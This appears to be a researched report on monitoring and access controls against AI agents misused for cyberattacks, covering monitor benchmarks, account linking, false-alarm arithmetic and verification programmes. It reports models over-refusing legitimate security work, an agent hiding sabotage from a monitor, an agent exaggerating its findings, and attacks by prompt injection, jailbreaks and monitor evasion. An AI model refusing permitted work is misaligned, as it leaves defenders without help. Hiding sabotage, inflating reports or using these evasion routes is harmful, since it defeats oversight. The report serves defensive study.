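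| Quotations picked from the run; how suspicious they are | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the whole run helped against decomposition attacks, as Chen and colleagues had found. Judging the agent's actions instead of overall intent barely changed the AUC on those attacks, but on injection attacks it raised the AUC from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.99. The intent monitor failed on injection because the planted instruction appears in every record, including those of harmless runs, where the agent ignored it. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless runs the highest possible score.

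Part of that failure comes from how harm is defined. An operator may well want to know that somebody planted an instruction, even if the agent ignored it. But stopping the run would be wrong, because the agent was doing its job.

The guard models had a similar weakness. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposition and 0.80 on injection. Replacing its list of harm categories with one written for the benchmark didn't improve its injection score. Model size also mattered. A two-billion-parameter model that judged actions scored 0.90 on decomposition but only 0.81 on injection, while a related 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.98 on injection. An operator who wants to save money on the monitor should test it separately on each kind of attack.

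### Where the flags landed

Even the best of these monitors placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the decomposition attacks. That figure overstates performance, because the researchers picked each monitor's threshold after seeing the results. When they set the threshold beforehand on a separate tenth of the harmless records, the share fell to 38% for the monitor that scored quotations, 21% for the one that judged the current action, and 4% for the one that judged overall intent.

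Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. With thresholds set beforehand, the monitor that judged current actions flagged 74% of the attacks before the window opened and under 1% after it closed, and it missed 4%. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or searching for a target's passwords. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was plainly a mistake.

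The low scores therefore don't mean that monitors usually notice an attack only after the damage is done. A security team might want a warning when an agent drafts a phishing email. But red teams also draft such emails for authorised tests of their own staff, so blocking every run at that stage would stop legitimate work. After an early flag, it makes more sense to watch the run more closely than to end it.

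Some of the gap also comes from how flags were scored. The monitor that judged overall intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which did not count. When the researchers moved those flags to the agent's next message, the monitor's share in the window rose from 17% to 41%. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share by 14 to 27 percentage points across the five monitors compared.

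Windows were much shorter for injection, with a median of two messages, than for decomposition, with a median of ten. A person can't intervene within two messages, so operators need an automatic block to stop an injection.

Monitors also often flagged runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of these runs, well above the 10% allowed. The one that judged overall intent flagged 82 to 99% with nearly every model, often because it treated the refusal itself as confirmation of a harmful purpose. These flags take up reviewers' time without preventing anything, since the agent has already stopped. A provider may still want to record them, because a user who gets one refusal can try again from another account.

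### Limits of the simulated data

One Gemma model wrote the agents' new messages and simulated the results of their tool calls without running any tools. Its prompt for the decomposition records also included the harmful goal, so those records may contain clues that a real run would lack. When the researchers regenerated 50 attacks without including the goal, the monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, which rules out one obvious clue but not others.

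The window depends on labels from another model, Claude Opus 5. When an OpenAI model labelled 40 of the same records, it chose exactly the same opening message in 27. With that much disagreement, small differences in timing between monitors mean little.

The records are also fixed, so they can't represent an attacker who adapts. The researchers had a model reword some records to get past the monitor. The model couldn't change the agent's actions, and it succeeded on at most 5 of 40 records. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with *SLEIGHT-Bench*, another 2026 benchmark, in which the agent itself tries to hide its sabotage. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 never caught 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs. The success rate of an attacker who directs an agent from outside probably falls between these results.

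### A memory for each user

If a user starts a new session for every task, no single run contains the whole attack. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that keep a memory for each user. It used dangerous questions, mainly about biology, split into parts that each looked innocent. Llama Guard 3, reading one part at a time, reached an AUC of only 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUC to 0.76.

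The simplest memory holds a user's most recent requests, but ordinary requests soon push the suspicious ones out. Brown and colleagues instead kept the 30 most suspicious-scoring requests out of as many as 400 and gave them to a model together. This raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small guard model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so the memory helped more when the model could connect the requests in it.

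The memory stays small however long a user's history is, and using it takes one extra call to a model. But false alarms rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. The method also assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user, which fails if an attacker opens several accounts. Brown and colleagues point out that opening new accounts takes money and effort, particularly where the provider checks identity or payment details, and that switching between accounts can look unusual.

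### Linking accounts and sessions

In February 2026, Anthropic described commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. According to The Hacker News (2026), one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Its users were collecting Claude's answers to train rival models, but a provider would face the same difficulty with a hacking operation spread over as many accounts.

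Providers look for things that separate accounts have in common:

- **Shared infrastructure.** Several accounts may use the same network address, payment card or server. A university or a large office can also put thousands of honest users behind one address.
- **Machine-speed requests.** GTG-1002's requests came in at several per second. Anthropic also noticed that the group fed Claude far more data than it got back as text, which suggested that Claude was analysing stolen files, not explaining things to a person. Legitimate pipelines are just as fast, however, and those that summarise documents have the same imbalance.
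- **Repeated tool patterns.** Accounts may connect the same unusual set of tools and call them in the same order. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing signals for long autonomous runs and for tools attached through MCP. A popular free scaffold will make thousands of unrelated customers look alike in this respect.

Each of these signals has an innocent explanation, so a provider has to combine them. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has built classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting" to recognise coordinated activity across accounts. Anthropic hasn't said how often these tools are wrong.

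The best published measurements come from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a study with the same lead author as the work on user memories. They built a pipeline that spread hacking exercises over many accounts, and an ordinary monitor caught it only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. Their own monitor works in four steps:

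1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding and places it in a group with similar activity from other accounts.
3. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the group has gathered enough suspicious activity from separate sessions, the system picks out the most suspicious examples.
4. A language model reads those examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

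Comparing a request with groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests reached the last step, so about 99% had almost no extra delay.

With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, each while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87%. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, so these figures don't measure how many attacks would have failed.

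The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked it for two months. It also became better at flagging their ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

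### What a provider cannot link

A provider sees only the use of its own models. If an attacker sends some tasks to Claude, some to an OpenAI model and the rest to an open-weight model, each company sees only part of the job. As Pramod and colleagues recount, Jones and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that a strong, safety-trained model can solve the difficult but innocent parts of a harmful job while a weak model does the easy but malicious ones, so the strong model's provider has no malicious request to find.

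Even the records of one company's model can be split across platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the proxy services spread traffic across Anthropic's own interface and other companies' cloud platforms, which sell access to the same models. Providers can partly compensate by sharing indicators. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic shares technical traces and descriptions of attackers' methods with partners in government and industry. A description of methods stays useful longer than a network address, which the attacker can change, but it also matches more innocent customers. Pooling customers' conversations would reveal more than either, but few customers would accept the loss of privacy.

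Even linking accounts within one company reduces users' privacy. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". To connect a request with one from last month, the provider must keep some record of both, and agents' records can contain source code, medical details or a company's plans. A store of the most suspicious requests is also an attractive target for thieves, and many of the people whose requests it holds will have done nothing wrong.

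A provider can reduce this drawback by storing scores and embeddings for most traffic and full text only for flagged runs, restricting who can open the records, and deleting them on a schedule. Embeddings still reveal a good deal about the original text, so they need protection too. Early deletion erases evidence of slow attacks. The lone activist in Anthropic's September 2026 report worked for a month, so a provider that kept records for a week would never have held more than a quarter of that campaign at any one time.

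### Why most alarms are false

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform handles a million runs, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. It would then flag 90 harmful runs and about 4,000 harmless ones.

- Of the 100 harmful runs, the monitor flags 90.
- Of the 999,900 harmless runs, it flags about 4,000.
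- Of the roughly 4,090 alarms, 90 are right, or about 2.2%.

If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the whole set takes about 340 hours, or nearly four hours for each real case. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless run in 11,000. The Oxford benchmark allowed a rate of 10%, at which only about one alarm in a thousand would be right on this platform, even with a high AUC. Most of the Gemma monitors the researchers tried at a 2% limit couldn't meet that limit.

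An operator also has to check whether a published false-alarm rate is per tool call or per run. Anthropic's 0.4% for auto mode was per tool call. If harmless runs have 50 tool calls each, and every call has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of those runs will have at least one.

A second monitor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it reads only the runs the first one flagged, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 real cases and about 40 false alarms, so two-thirds of the remaining alarms are correct. But if the two monitors tend to misjudge the same harmless runs, and the second wrongly confirms a quarter of those it reads, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 7 or 8% of the alarms are correct. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions is therefore a poor second check.

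Monitoring a riskier group more closely helps in the same way. Among accounts that share infrastructure with a banned account, perhaps one run in 100 is harmful. About 69% of the original monitor's alarms there would be correct.

### Choosing a response

If a platform banned an account after every alarm in the original example, it would ban about 44 innocent customers for each guilty one, assuming one alarm per customer. If it ignored alarms because most are false, it would miss 90 harmful runs. It needs responses that do little harm to innocent users while the evidence is weak.

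Acting on an alarm makes sense when the chance that it is right, times the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, times the harm that acting would do to an innocent user. When 2.2% of alarms are right, the harm prevented has to be more than 44 times the harm done by a mistake. Delaying the deletion of a company's backups for ten minutes easily meets that threshold, but closing a customer's account usually doesn't.

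| Response | Cost of a false alarm | When to use it | In the search for hacking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Some loss of privacy | Every run | The agent looks up password-testing tools |
| Slow down | A delay | A weak alarm on a fast run | The agent begins listing login pages at many unrelated organisations |
| Ask for verification | An interruption, and work for honest users | The right answer depends on a fact that the user can prove | The user wants to scan a server that is not on the authorised list |
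| Human review | Staff time, and a stranger reading private work | Several independent signs, or linked accounts | Five new accounts prepare the same scan |
| Block the action | A failed task | A broken fixed rule, or harm that nobody could undo | The agent tries to connect to an unauthorised address |
| Suspend the account | The customer loses the service | Strong evidence about the customer, usually after review | The agent tries stolen passwords at thirty organisations |

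Slowing a run gives reviewers time to check it. If a reviewer takes an hour to reach an alarm, a pipeline that sends five requests a second can make 18,000 requests in that time, but only 360 if it is slowed to one every ten seconds. An hour at that speed would seriously affect few honest users, although it might affect a company that relies on agents to answer its customers.

Anthropic uses several of these responses together. Guru and colleagues report that its most capable models have safeguards that block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Riskier dual-use work goes through a verification programme for security professionals. This division makes sense because a scan can be legitimate if it is done with permission, while no credential would justify developing ransomware.

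### After a confirmed case

Once a reviewer confirms that a run is harmful, the operator has to contain it before working out everything that happened:

1. Stop the run, including every subagent and scheduled task, and revoke the keys and tokens that the agents could use.
2. Copy the logs, messages and files to a place that neither the agents nor the user can reach, and suspend automatic deletion.
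3. Establish whether the account's owner is the attacker or another victim. In a hijacked pipeline or a stolen account, the owner needs help and new passwords, not a ban.
4. Search for linked accounts and earlier runs with the same tools, targets or infrastructure.
5. Warn the organisations that the agents attacked, and tell them which systems and passwords were involved.
6. Report the case to the authorities where the law or the seriousness of the harm requires it, and share indicators with other providers.
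7. Add the case to the tests for the monitor, then measure false alarms again, because a rule written to catch one attacker may also catch honest customers.

The warning in step 5 should go out before the investigation is complete, because a ban cuts the attacker off from the model but not from any stolen passwords. Investigators may want to leave an account open for a while to find others connected to it, but every extra hour puts the victims at further risk. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic banned accounts before finishing its investigation, which used Claude to analyze the data. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

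A suspended customer needs a way to appeal to a person who didn't make the original decision. Reviewers make mistakes too, and successful appeals are one of the few ways a provider can learn how many of its "confirmed" cases were false.

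## Controlling who gets access, and where that control ends

A provider has trouble judging a search for hacking tools mainly because it doesn't know who is asking. It can check a customer's identity and line of work in advance, then relax its safeguards for people whose job is to defend systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes. Neither programme can stop an attacker who steals somebody else's access or runs a model that no provider controls.

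### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. According to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic offered a single level of access until October, when it introduced three.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | What it unlocks |
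|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Fewer blocks on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) | The same models, with safeguards adjusted for offensive work |
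| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same models, with safeguards adjusted for the highest-risk tests |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, testing of fixes | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

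Individuals have to show Anthropic a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI also checks identity and requires individuals to register at least one physical security key. Applicants for the offensive tiers have to provide more evidence. A penetration-testing firm that wants Anthropic's Red Team Access needs an industry accreditation or similar proof, and an in-house red team has to document its members' skills and the company's security programme.

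The in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over each system has approved the test in advance. Anthropic therefore verifies who the testers are but relies on their word about which system owners have agreed. A dishonest member of a verified red team could still use the model to attack a former employer, so the provider has to keep monitoring customers after approving them.

The defensive and offensive tiers differ greatly in what they permit. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from OpenAI's internal test of advanced offensive requests. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of them, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, and Sol with Daybreak Blue 2%. Blue may help with malware analysis, but on this evidence it does almost nothing for someone who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

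In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to widen access with Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. For individuals, the two companies' positions have since roughly reversed. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use the latest Mythos model with relaxed safeguards, whereas the same person with Daybreak Blue gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and no access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models. The most capable of those, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval even within Daybreak Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers.

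Some activity stays off limits to everyone. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI prohibits unauthorised access and the theft of passwords or data, among other abuses. Its programme also leaves some safeguards on, so approved customers may still have requests refused.

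Both companies want records of what approved customers do. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default its staff review activity that automated checks have flagged. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it. For these customers, Anthropic is testing a system that Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* as looking for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

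Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, though customers can arrange it separately. Those who use GPT-6 Cyber without retention must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* explains that OpenAI wants to detect dangerous patterns while limiting who can see the underlying information.

### Legitimate security work that gets refused

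The programmes exist because ordinary safeguards also block defenders. Their requests belong to the group in the four-group refusal test that sounds harmful but isn't. Researchers often have to guess whether a request was honest, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) avoided this by using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The study found that models systematically refused legitimate requests containing security terms. It warns that such refusals do more damage in agents, which can't ask the user what they meant.

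The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better. Anthropic's models completed nearly all the dual-use and benign coding requests in the company's September tests, but those tests did not include the extra safeguards in its products. No one has published the share of legitimate security work that a live service blocks.

Individual complaints give some idea of what the blocks are like. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product the author was developing. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it from continuing. The author objected to waiting several business days for an exemption, handing over an ID and giving up data-retention exemptions, with no guarantee of approval. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* ("Claude's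 cyber protection slows security work"), adds that the developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, and that the post drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

As Cornelißen notes, this is one person's experience, and the post doesn't identify the Claude model. Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on one's own systems, and a block doesn't necessarily mean the user broke the policy. Anthropic says everyday secure development needs no verification. It now aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days, and it acknowledges that approved users will sometimes be blocked from work their tier allows.

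Those replies address the complaint about delay better than the complaint about the block itself. The developer was doing work that Anthropic considers ordinary, so verification should not have been necessary. After the developer moved to an open-weight model, Anthropic could also no longer see the work, and if attackers make the same move, it loses the chance to detect them.

Refusals can also hinder investigators after an attack. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* ("AI refused to investigate an incident. Safety filters have begun to hinder the analysis of real attacks") that Claude refused to read another agent's code. An investigator who has to wait two days for approval may lose the chance to contain the intruder. Security teams should therefore apply for access before they need it and test it on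 an old case.

### Small teams, independent researchers and excluded countries

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that gated models protect companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on cannot afford them. Large firms such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks have access to GPT-6 Cyber, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software may receive only the resulting bug reports, or the attacks.

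In response, Anthropic lets open-source maintainers and independent researchers apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic also has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms without the usual accreditation. These firms need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and an example of recent work.

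A freelance penetration tester still can't get either company's offensive tier as an individual. The terms may also discourage small firms. Under the contract in OpenAI's *Ζητήστε πρόσβαση στο Trusted Access for Cyber* ("Request access to Trusted Access for Cyber"), the customer must cover damages OpenAI owes to others because of a breach, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large company can insure against that risk more easily than a firm with three employees.

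Access can be harder to get through another company's product. In a forum thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, support staff for the programming tool Cursor told a user that enterprise teams could join Anthropic's programme through Cursor but people on individual plans could not. Individuals can also lose access by mistake. OpenAI has apologised for a verification error that led it to remove some Daybreak Blue users, who then had to apply again.

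Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, though it says it may expand. Anthropic considers each applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the applicant's access to other uses, and the risk that a government could compel the applicant to hand that access over. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations in the United States and abroad.

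These concerns are reasonable, since a security team can't refuse its own government as easily as it can refuse a criminal. But attackers also target countries that lack access. BOSSAI's victims were in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, and GTG-10007 took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month under its arrangement with the company. Defenders elsewhere may have to rely on the public models, which have stricter safeguards, or on open-weight models.

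### Stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

An attacker who can't pass an identity check can use the account of someone who has. Programs usually identify themselves to a model provider with an API key, a string of characters that works much like a password. Anthropic observes that a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing time at the owner's expense, and hide behind it, because the provider attributes the activity to the owner.

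GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, had earlier broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment, causing it to reveal the vendor's keys for several providers' models. From then on, the group used the stolen keys to run its attacks against that vendor and others.

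The group's real aim was to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. The group was determined and had easily obtained models already on sale, but the restriction on the unreleased model held.

The lone activist in Anthropic's report, a French speaker labelled GTG-50029, got keys without such a break-in by building a scanner that searched publicly available software packages for ones their owners had left inside. The attacker spread requests over several keys so that the requests mixed with the owners' traffic, and ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. One theft took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

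Fraudulent resellers use stolen keys to sell cheap access to Claude and other models, replacing each key when it stops working. Buyers can be victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it called discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

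Attackers don't need a key to use AI models that people have left open to the internet. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that looks for such models, and for exposed MCP servers, then uses them to run its attacks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The captured instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning, stealing passwords and installing software that mines cryptocurrency.

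The honeypot didn't run those tools, so the capture shows the agent's design but provides little evidence of how well it works. The honeypot had received more than 127,000 outside requests by the time Symantec published its report. This suggests that an exposed model will soon attract traffic, though many of the requests may have come from harmless scanners.

The owners of AI keys can do the most about this kind of theft. Anthropic advises customers to protect them as carefully as the credentials for their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised sellers. Owners can keep keys out of published software, give each one a spending limit, and investigate use at odd hours. Anyone who runs a model privately should require a login.

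Short-lived keys also help. Anthropic has required members of Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen key for about three weeks; a seven-day limit would have cut that to one week at most. The activist would have needed at least five keys to keep going for a month, though this would not have stopped someone with an automatic supply of keys. The rule also covers only the programme's members, and most keys that leak into public software probably belong to ordinary customers.

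The provider, for its part, can revoke a stolen key, warn the owner and look for linked accounts.

### Operation Snowball and open-weight models

If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, there is no key to revoke. Operation Snowball is a recent example. In November 2026, the security research group Malbear Labs reported that an agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Like Acronis in the BOSSAI case, the researchers found the attacker's own files. These were in a working folder left open to the internet, which held more than 70 session transcripts.

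*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agent ran on DeepSeek Flash with a very long jailbreak prompt, and that the transcripts contained no refusals. The operator, who wrote in Chinese, set the targets, put three machines off limits, and otherwise mostly told the agent to continue or stop. When security software blocked one attack, the agent changed its approach without being told to.

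The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of login details. It also claimed to have reached billing records, as well as millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password. Mascellino notes that Malbear doesn't say whether it checked these claims with any victim, or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations. Agents in earlier campaigns often exaggerated their findings, so the claims about patient records need confirmation.

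The report does not specify whether the attacker ran the model privately or rented it from a hosting company. A host could have closed the account, but the attacker could then have moved the same model elsewhere. In either case, verification at Anthropic or OpenAI would have made no difference.

If the target had installed the available fixes and changed the default password, it would have closed every route that Malbear confirmed or the agent described in detail. The agent got in through a flaw for which the manufacturer had issued a fix in August, then went further using two flaws that had been public since 2020 and 2013. The security software helped even though the agent got around it, because each blocked attempt was a warning that somebody could have acted on during the two weeks.

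Outside services can also limit an agent like this, whichever model it runs on. A login page can slow repeated guesses, and a database can block exports of millions of records to an account that normally reads a few dozen. These limits also inconvenience honest staff with unusual jobs, so the service needs a way for a person to lift them.

### PentAGI and other public attack frameworks

An attacker still has to connect a model to its tools, but free software now handles much of this. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists PentAGI among the public frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffolding GTG-1002 had to build itself. GTG-50020 used an open-source penetration-testing platform whose agents tested victims' web applications unsupervised, and the CyberStrikeAI attacks on Japanese organisations also used a public tool.

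Nobody can recall frameworks that people have already downloaded, and red teams use them legitimately. If the attacker rents the model, customer verification gives the provider a reason to treat two customers differently even when their patterns of tool calls are identical. If the framework runs on an open-weight model, defence again depends on the outside services and the target.

A public framework also helps defenders, who can run it against their own systems first. If an organisation fixes everything that PentAGI finds, an attacker with the same framework and a similar model will probably find less, though one with a stronger model may still find flaws that the organisation's own test missed.

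### The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment

Ordinary security matters in all three situations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

The cases above mostly support this. Snowball's agent exploited old flaws, and BOSSAI's agents broke into a dispatch company through a default password. The activist is a partial exception, having entered at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw that installing updates promptly would not have closed. GTG-50029 also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the attacker back in. A victim in that position has to check the backups before relying on them.

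The agency could judge only the attacks it had seen, and the most skilful ones are the hardest to notice. Its assessment also doesn't mean that organisations will find good practice easy. A company with thousands of machines may need weeks to install an update everywhere, and faster attackers leave it less time. Organisations should start with exposed systems, default passwords and old software, because cheap automated attacks now find these more quickly.

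### Whether restricting the strongest models buys time

If most attacks use old weaknesses, the case for restricting the best models has to rest on the new weaknesses those models could find. OpenAI makes this case in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen systems before attackers have equivalent tools. Despite his doubts about who benefits, O'Shei agrees that the head start is useful. He notes that OpenAI had already shown a pipeline that found and patched hundreds of flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet.

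Some evidence suggests that access restrictions work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and every cyber case in its report involved weaker models. However, Anthropic can report only what it detected, and Mythos had few users for part of that period.

Opponents of restriction argue that it can weaken defenders more than attackers. In June 2026, US government limits led to the sudden shutdown of Fable 5, which *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as a model built to help with advanced security work. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with GLM-5.2. Their objection applies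 most strongly to a complete ban, since verified access still gives some defenders the model. Later Fable models are now available on Anthropic's paid plans.

Secrecy also makes a model harder to evaluate. When only a few organisations can run it, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues, outsiders can't easily check how many of its findings are false, how good its fixes are, or which projects benefit. The public then has to trust the provider about both the value of the head start and the danger that justifies it.

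The value of the extra time depends on how quickly people repair the flaws that models find. Suppose a restricted model finds 500 serious flaws in the six months before an open-weight model of similar ability appears, and maintainers can fix 50 a month. At the end of the six months, 200 flaws will still be open. Paying maintainers might get some of those fixed, but doubling the number of defenders with access would only find more flaws.

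Restricting access therefore probably gives useful time to companies and projects that can turn a finding into a fix, and giving more of them access would make better use of that time. The restriction does much less for organisations that don't install the fixes. One of the flaws that Snowball's agent exploited had been public for thirteen years.
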